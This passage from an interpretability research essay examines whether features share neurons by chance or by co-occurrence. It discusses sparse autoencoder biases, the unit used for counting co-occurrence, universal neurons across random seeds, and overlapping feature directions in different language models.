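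Suppose two features each occur in 1% of inputs. The table compares a latent that fires only for both with two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension:

| Joint rate | Error with a merged latent | Error with a shared dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Autoencoder training also limits or penalizes active latents, while ordinary training doesn't penalize active neurons. The rate-distortion result is therefore compatible with the prediction about neurons but isn't evidence for it.

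### How autoencoders can bias the test

Absorption and merging can both hide pairs of features that would contradict the prediction. In the absorption experiment, the more common feature occurs in 25% of inputs, so if another feature occurs only with it, the pair's true lift is 1/0.25 = 4. If absorption is complete, their two latents never fire together and the measured lift is 0. If the autoencoder instead merges two features into one latent, the pair is missing from the data.

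Comparing matched pairs may not correct this, because features that share neurons can point in more similar directions, which makes them easier to merge. Suppose a latent points halfway between two feature directions of length 1. When only one feature is present, the latent leaves a squared error of ½ if the directions are perpendicular and ¼ if they are 60 degrees apart. Merging would then remove more pairs from the group that shares neurons than from the comparison group.

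Some latents are also close copies of single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 262,144 latents trained on a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Only 4.39% of the latents closely matched a single neuron, but they accounted for 19.2% of latent activity. If a neuron is polysemantic, a latent that copies it probably mixes the same features. Using only latents that reappear when the autoencoder is retrained would make this problem worse, because about 76% of those were copies of neurons.

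Autoencoders can also split one feature into several latents, which creates misleading support for the prediction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two latents from Pythia-160M with nearly the same direction. One fires for definite articles and the other mainly for possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. If both are parts of one feature, they will look like two features that share neurons and rarely occur together, even though the network never combined two features.

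The two features may still have a lift above 1. If they fire on 316 and 57 tokens in a sample of N, chance predicts 316 × 57/N joint firings, which is fewer than the seven observed if N is greater than about 2,600.

The method of choosing latents can have a similar effect. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an autoencoder that selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Once it selects a latent, little remains for another with almost the same direction to explain. Latents with similar directions will therefore rarely fire together, whatever the language model does.

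Confusing a word with its senses affects surveys of neurons and can affect this test too. A larger autoencoder doesn't necessarily help. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that between 18% and 32% of active autoencoder latents for GPT-2 failed to distinguish senses of the same word, and the share was nearly the same in an autoencoder with four times as many latents.

Merging hides pairs with high lift, and splitting adds pairs with low lift, so both can make the prediction look more accurate than it is. Researchers could estimate the size of this bias by adding artificial features with known co-occurrence rates to the activations and checking which pairs the autoencoder recovers. It may miss features that occur together too often, since *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies a critical level of co-occurrence above which its own training method fails to find all the features.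 Researchers could avoid autoencoders by using the sparse transformer built by Korznikov and colleagues, whose mostly monosemantic neurons can serve as the features.

### Tokens, passages and images

The result can also depend on whether co-occurrence is counted by passage or by token. Suppose a collection of text has 1,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each. Two features occur in the same 100 passages. In each of those passages, each feature is active at 100 tokens, but the two are never active at the same token.

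| Unit | Rate of each feature | Joint rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

If these features share a neuron, the pair supports the prediction when we count tokens and contradicts it when we count passages.

Long passages also make it harder to detect any relationship between common features. If a feature is active at 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, it occurs in about 92% of 256-token blocks. Two such features cannot have a lift above 1.08 when we measure co-occurrence by block, even if they are always active at the same tokens.

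Features interfere within a neuron only at the same token, but Li and colleagues measured co-occurrence within blocks of text. Latents that fire in the same block may rarely fire at the same token, so the result challenges the prediction less than it seems to. For example, fragments of a split feature could easily have similar directions and often fire in the same block, but rarely at the same token. Prieto and colleagues also used blocks of text, which raises the same issue.

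Co-occurrence within a passage can also matter, because attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can add together information from several tokens. Two features active at different tokens may then interfere in a later layer. To test for this, researchers would have to count which features are active at the token that receives the information.

For images, the right unit for counting co-occurrence depends on the layer. InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron can respond to a cat and a car at different positions, so counting whole images would overstate the interference in layers like this one. The right unit there is the position, or the patch in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. But ResNet-50 averages the activations of its last convolutional layer over all positions before it classifies an image. If a neuron in that layer responds to lipstick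 in one corner and a wild boar in another, the average combines the two responses, so the right unit is the whole image.

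## Do the same features share neurons in different networks?

To find out whether the features that share a neuron depend on the network's initial weights, researchers have to train the network again on the same data with a new random seed, which changes those weights. The new network should combine different features if the pairings depend on chance at initialization, but at least some pairs should recur if they depend on something in the data.

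In their 2022 article on toy models, Elhage and colleagues note that correlations in the data can lead different models to learn the same mixtures of features. Researchers therefore can't reliably detect polysemantic neurons by comparing models. That method would work if networks grouped features at random, because a random mixture would have no counterpart in another model.

Comparing networks trained from different seeds can show what determines which features share neurons, but not whether the network has too few neurons. For example, the toy models trained on uncorrelated features in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* had too few dimensions to give each feature its own, yet which features overlapped varied between runs. Testing for a shortage of neurons requires comparing networks of different widths.

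### How many pairs should recur?

In the accidental account, a network with 256 features and 256 neurons ends up with about 64 neurons that carry two features each. The number of these pairs that we should expect to find again in a second network depends on how many pairs could have formed:

| Pairs that can share a neuron | Possible pairs | Expected number in common |
|---|---|---|
| Any two features | 32,640 | 0.13 |
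| A code feature and a prose feature (128 of each) | 16,384 | 0.25 |
| A feature and one of its four suitable partners | 512 | 8 |

In the second row, co-occurrence strongly influences which features share a neuron, because the networks never combine two features from the same kind of text. Even so, two networks would have a pair in common only about one time in five, so a lack of recurring pairs doesn't show that co-occurrence is irrelevant. It would be more informative to check whether both networks combine the same kinds of features, such as code with prose, or whether pairs that share a neuron have low lift in both.

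If many of the same pairs of features shared neurons in different networks, that would be evidence against pure chance, but it would not necessarily support the prediction. Networks could repeatedly combine two features because the features rarely occur together, because they often do, or because they are related in some other way.

### Neurons that recur across random seeds

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds, using five copies each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They subtracted a baseline from each correlation, the best correlation with random mixtures of the other copy's neurons, and averaged the differences over the four other copies. They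 counted a neuron as universal if this average was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.16%. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 Small, so size doesn't explain the difference between those two.

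Most universal neurons had a clear meaning. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and others to the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a neuron responded most strongly to that letter and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.

The activation statistics also suggest that universal neurons are monosemantic. Before the nonlinear function, a universal neuron's value was usually negative and occasionally very positive, as we would expect from a detector of one rare feature. The values of other neurons were close to normally distributed, which would fit neurons that respond to many features, because a sum of many small, independent contributions is approximately normal. But like the negative biases of universal neurons, this evidence is indirect, because a detector of two rare features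 would look much the same.

These results fit the idea that monosemantic neurons recur across networks and polysemantic ones mostly don't. They also fit the capacity account, in which the most important features get a neuron to themselves. Universal neurons have large weights, which suggests that these neurons are important, because weight decay penalizes large weights.

However, the method could hardly detect pairs of features that share a neuron in both networks. Suppose two neurons, one from each network, respond equally to ten features each and have two of those features in common. If all the features are independent and have equal variance, the neurons' correlation is only 0.2, so neither would count as universal despite the shared pair.

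Conversely, two neurons can be strongly correlated even though they combine different features. If one neuron computes 2A + B and another computes 2A + C, their correlation is 0.8 because both mainly detect A. So a universal neuron may be polysemantic in a different way in each network.

Gurnee and colleagues considered a similar possibility for neurons within one network. They found many that seemed to duplicate each other, including 105 that responded to the start of the text. Very few had nearly identical weights, so these neurons may respond to the same common features but different rare ones. Or they may detect the same feature with independent errors, which the network can average out. Dropout on individual neurons would encourage such duplicates, but these models applied dropout only to the output of the whole layer.

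### Overlapping directions in different models

*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the same unrelated features overlap in different language models. It compares Pythia-70M with GPT-2 Small, which have different developers and training data. For each model, it uses sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents and measures the overlap between two latents as the cosine similarity of their directions.

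To decide which latents were unrelated, they had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each one. A second model converted the descriptions into vectors, and the cosine between two vectors measured how similar the descriptions were. Gong and colleagues then selected pairs that met three conditions:

- The overlap between the two latents was above 0.4.
- The similarity between their descriptions was below 0.2.
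- The pair had a counterpart in the other model, with a similarity between the pairs' descriptions above 0.5.

They found 459,229 such pairs. Recurring combinations included places with data types in programming languages, and medical and cellular biology with punctuation patterns. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, judged whether the latents in each pair were related after all, and at least one of them found a plausible relation in 27.7% of cases.

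In a summary of the work, Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models is "NOT random". They think this challenges theories that treat polysemanticity as an accident of training.

The number of shared pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how many would match by chance. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 10% of all pairs of descriptions had a similarity above 0.4. If 1% of descriptions in one model matched a given description in the other with a similarity above 0.5, each latent in a pair would have about 330 matches in an autoencoder for the other model, and the pair would have over 100,000 possible counterparts. If only one in 10,000 of these overlapped strongly by chance, the pair would have about ten matches.

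Near-copies of a latent also inflate the count. If ten similar latents for place names each overlap with all ten similar latents for data types, they form 100 pairs, although the model has combined only two topics. Shuffling the descriptions among latents with similar amounts of overlap and recounting the matches would give a baseline.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether overlap in the two small models predicts how words affect each other in three larger ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, a place name became one of the 30 most likely next tokens in 28.2% of cases with words linked to strongly overlapping latents and in 24.5% with random words. The effect was clearest for places, numbers and scientific terms, and was not significant for colours in any of the larger models.

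Even the clearer results are inconsistent. Pythia-70M was one of the two models the overlaps came from, yet for scientific terms, words linked to overlapping latents had less effect on it than random words did (23.1% compared with 28.6%). The effects in larger models may therefore have a cause other than shared overlap between directions.

The study didn't measure co-occurrence, so it doesn't show that the overlapping features rarely occur together. One recurring pair combines "Beethoven" with expressions of frustration. Both judges considered the latents unrelated, but Gong and colleagues suggest that the two may occur together because of Beethoven's deafness. If so, this pair is the opposite of what the prediction implies. The selection also left out negative overlap, which toy models learn for mutually exclusive features.

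### Why directions can recur when neurons don't

Two features can overlap in the same way in two networks without sharing a neuron in both. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that independently trained transformers compute the same function, but their residual streams differ by a random rotation. For each pair of models, one matrix fitted on a single batch of activations was enough to transfer autoencoder latents from one model to the other. The models ranged from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M.

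A rotation changes the coordinates of vectors but preserves the angles between them. If "Christmas" and "December" point in similar directions in one network, they still do after a rotation. Gong and colleagues calculated each cosine within a single model, so rotations don't affect their comparison.

But the residual stream has no neurons. In a layer with neurons, a rotation can change which features share a neuron, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "car". This could be why some patterns of overlap recur while only a few percent of neurons have a close counterpart in another network.

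Gong and colleagues also counted how many groups of similar latents had a strong connection to each neuron in each model. Some neurons had strong connections to more than 500 groups. These counts don't show whether the same groups share a neuron in both models. To find out, researchers would have to match features across the models, list the pairs that share a neuron in each, and compare the number of pairs on both lists with the number expected by chance.

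### Word forms and real relations

Some recurring pairs may combine features that only look unrelated. In one pair found by Gong and colleagues, one latent responded to playing cards and the other to people who wrote economic studies. A possible link, identified by GPT-5-mini, is that "Card" is also an economist's surname. In another pair, one latent responded to the letters "acher" and the other to researchers who study the minimum wage, one of whom is named Wascher.

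Two models that use similar tokens could learn these overlaps independently, because each starts with one representation of "card" for all its meanings. This fits the finding in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. The same pair of features would then share neurons in both models even if neither model were short of neurons. Low lift would not rule out this explanation, as with the two senses of "bank".

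Other pairs may have related meanings that their descriptions don't show. Gong and colleagues tested this with 3,800 pairs of overlapping latents. For each, they found another pair whose descriptions were about equally dissimilar but whose directions hardly overlapped, and asked GPT-5-mini which pair was more closely related. It chose the overlapping pair in 64.3% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The descriptions therefore leave out some real relations, but it is unclear how many.

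The judges' verdicts on individual pairs are also unreliable. DeepSeek-V3 considered 9.5% of the pairs related and GPT-5-mini 26.8%. They agreed on 80.9% of the pairs, but at these rates they would agree on about 69% by chance. The 27.7% with a plausible relation is therefore a rough estimate, and some of the remaining pairs may have relations that neither judge recognized.

The autoencoders could add shared structure of their own, because they were trained with similar methods. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that latents can be somewhat arbitrary, and cite research in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. They also cite a study that applied autoencoders to transformers with random weights. Such transformers would be a useful control, because if the same pairs overlapped in them, the overlap would have to come from the tokens or the autoencoder rather than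 from anything the models learned.

### When do features get their neurons?

If initial weights determine which features share a neuron, the pairs should form early in training. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five copies of GPT-2 Small at three points in training:

| Training steps | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.74% |
| 200,000 | 5.56% |
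| 300,000 | 5.71% |

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. Most of these neurons evidently had a stable role by 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training. But by then a network has long since moved away from its initial weights, so we can't tell from this result whether those weights determined the neurons' roles. The result also concerns neurons that probably have one main feature, not pairs of features that share a polysemantic neuron.

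*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that most features begin to form around a particular point in training, and that more complex ones appear later. In the model by Lecomte and colleagues, by contrast, all features are available from the first step and compete for neurons at the same time. When a late feature forms in a language model, neurons already carry other features, so its largest weight at that moment may depend on what the network has learned so far, and therefore on the data as well as the seed.

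Apparent polysemanticity can also decrease for reasons unrelated to features sharing neurons. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) describes features that at first respond to every sense of a token and later sometimes narrow to the most prominent one. One example is the word "firm", which can mean "solid" or "company". Researchers who counted the two senses as separate features would conclude that training had separated a pair. Interference between the senses could not have caused this separation, because the two hardly ever occur at the same token.

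To follow pairs of features that share a neuron, researchers would need a fixed set of features and frequent checkpoints from the start of training. If the accidental account is right, many of the final pairs should be predictable from the initial weights. If training then separates features that often occur together, the average lift of the pairs that share a neuron should fall over time.

### Adding neurons

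In the simplest capacity account, features no longer have to share neurons once there are as many neurons as features, but in the accidental account, sharing declines only gradually as neurons are added, in line with the n²/4m estimate from *Incidental polysemanticity*.

In the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, by contrast, the number of monosemantic neurons rose with width, and networks with modestly more neurons than features could have at least one monosemantic neuron for every feature. That is far fewer neurons than would be needed to avoid almost all collisions under the accidental account. Whether training found such a solution, however, depended on the learning rate as well as the width.

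Other training settings mattered too. Starting with negative biases worked about as well as penalising neuron activity directly. When the task was to compute absolute values, reducing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) led to more monosemantic neurons, which is consistent with the idea that this penalty favours sharing. Comparisons between widths should try several learning rates and penalties at each width, because settings that suit a narrow network may lead a wider one to a different kind of solution.

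The effect of width is harder to interpret in language models. *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) reports that monosemantic neurons become less prominent as models grow. This seems to contradict both accounts, since larger models have more neurons. It also seems to conflict with *Neurons in Large Language Models*, which found that larger models have more neurons that respond to only a few n-grams. The studies use different measures, so both findings could be correct.

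The main difficulty is that larger models also learn more features. If the number of features always equals the number of neurons, the accidental account predicts that a quarter of neurons will be polysemantic at any width. If there are always twice as many features as neurons, the capacity account predicts that sharing will continue at any width. A constant fraction of polysemantic neurons would therefore be compatible with either account.

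To keep the features fixed, researchers could extend the experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, who trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192 mostly monosemantic neurons. Researchers could train dense layers of several widths to imitate the same sparse layer, with many seeds at each width. They could then check which features share a neuron under each seed, and how often those features are active together. With 8,192 dense neurons, each feature could have its own neuron, but if collisions occurred as in the model by Lecomte and colleagues, about 2,048 of the neurons would still carry two features.
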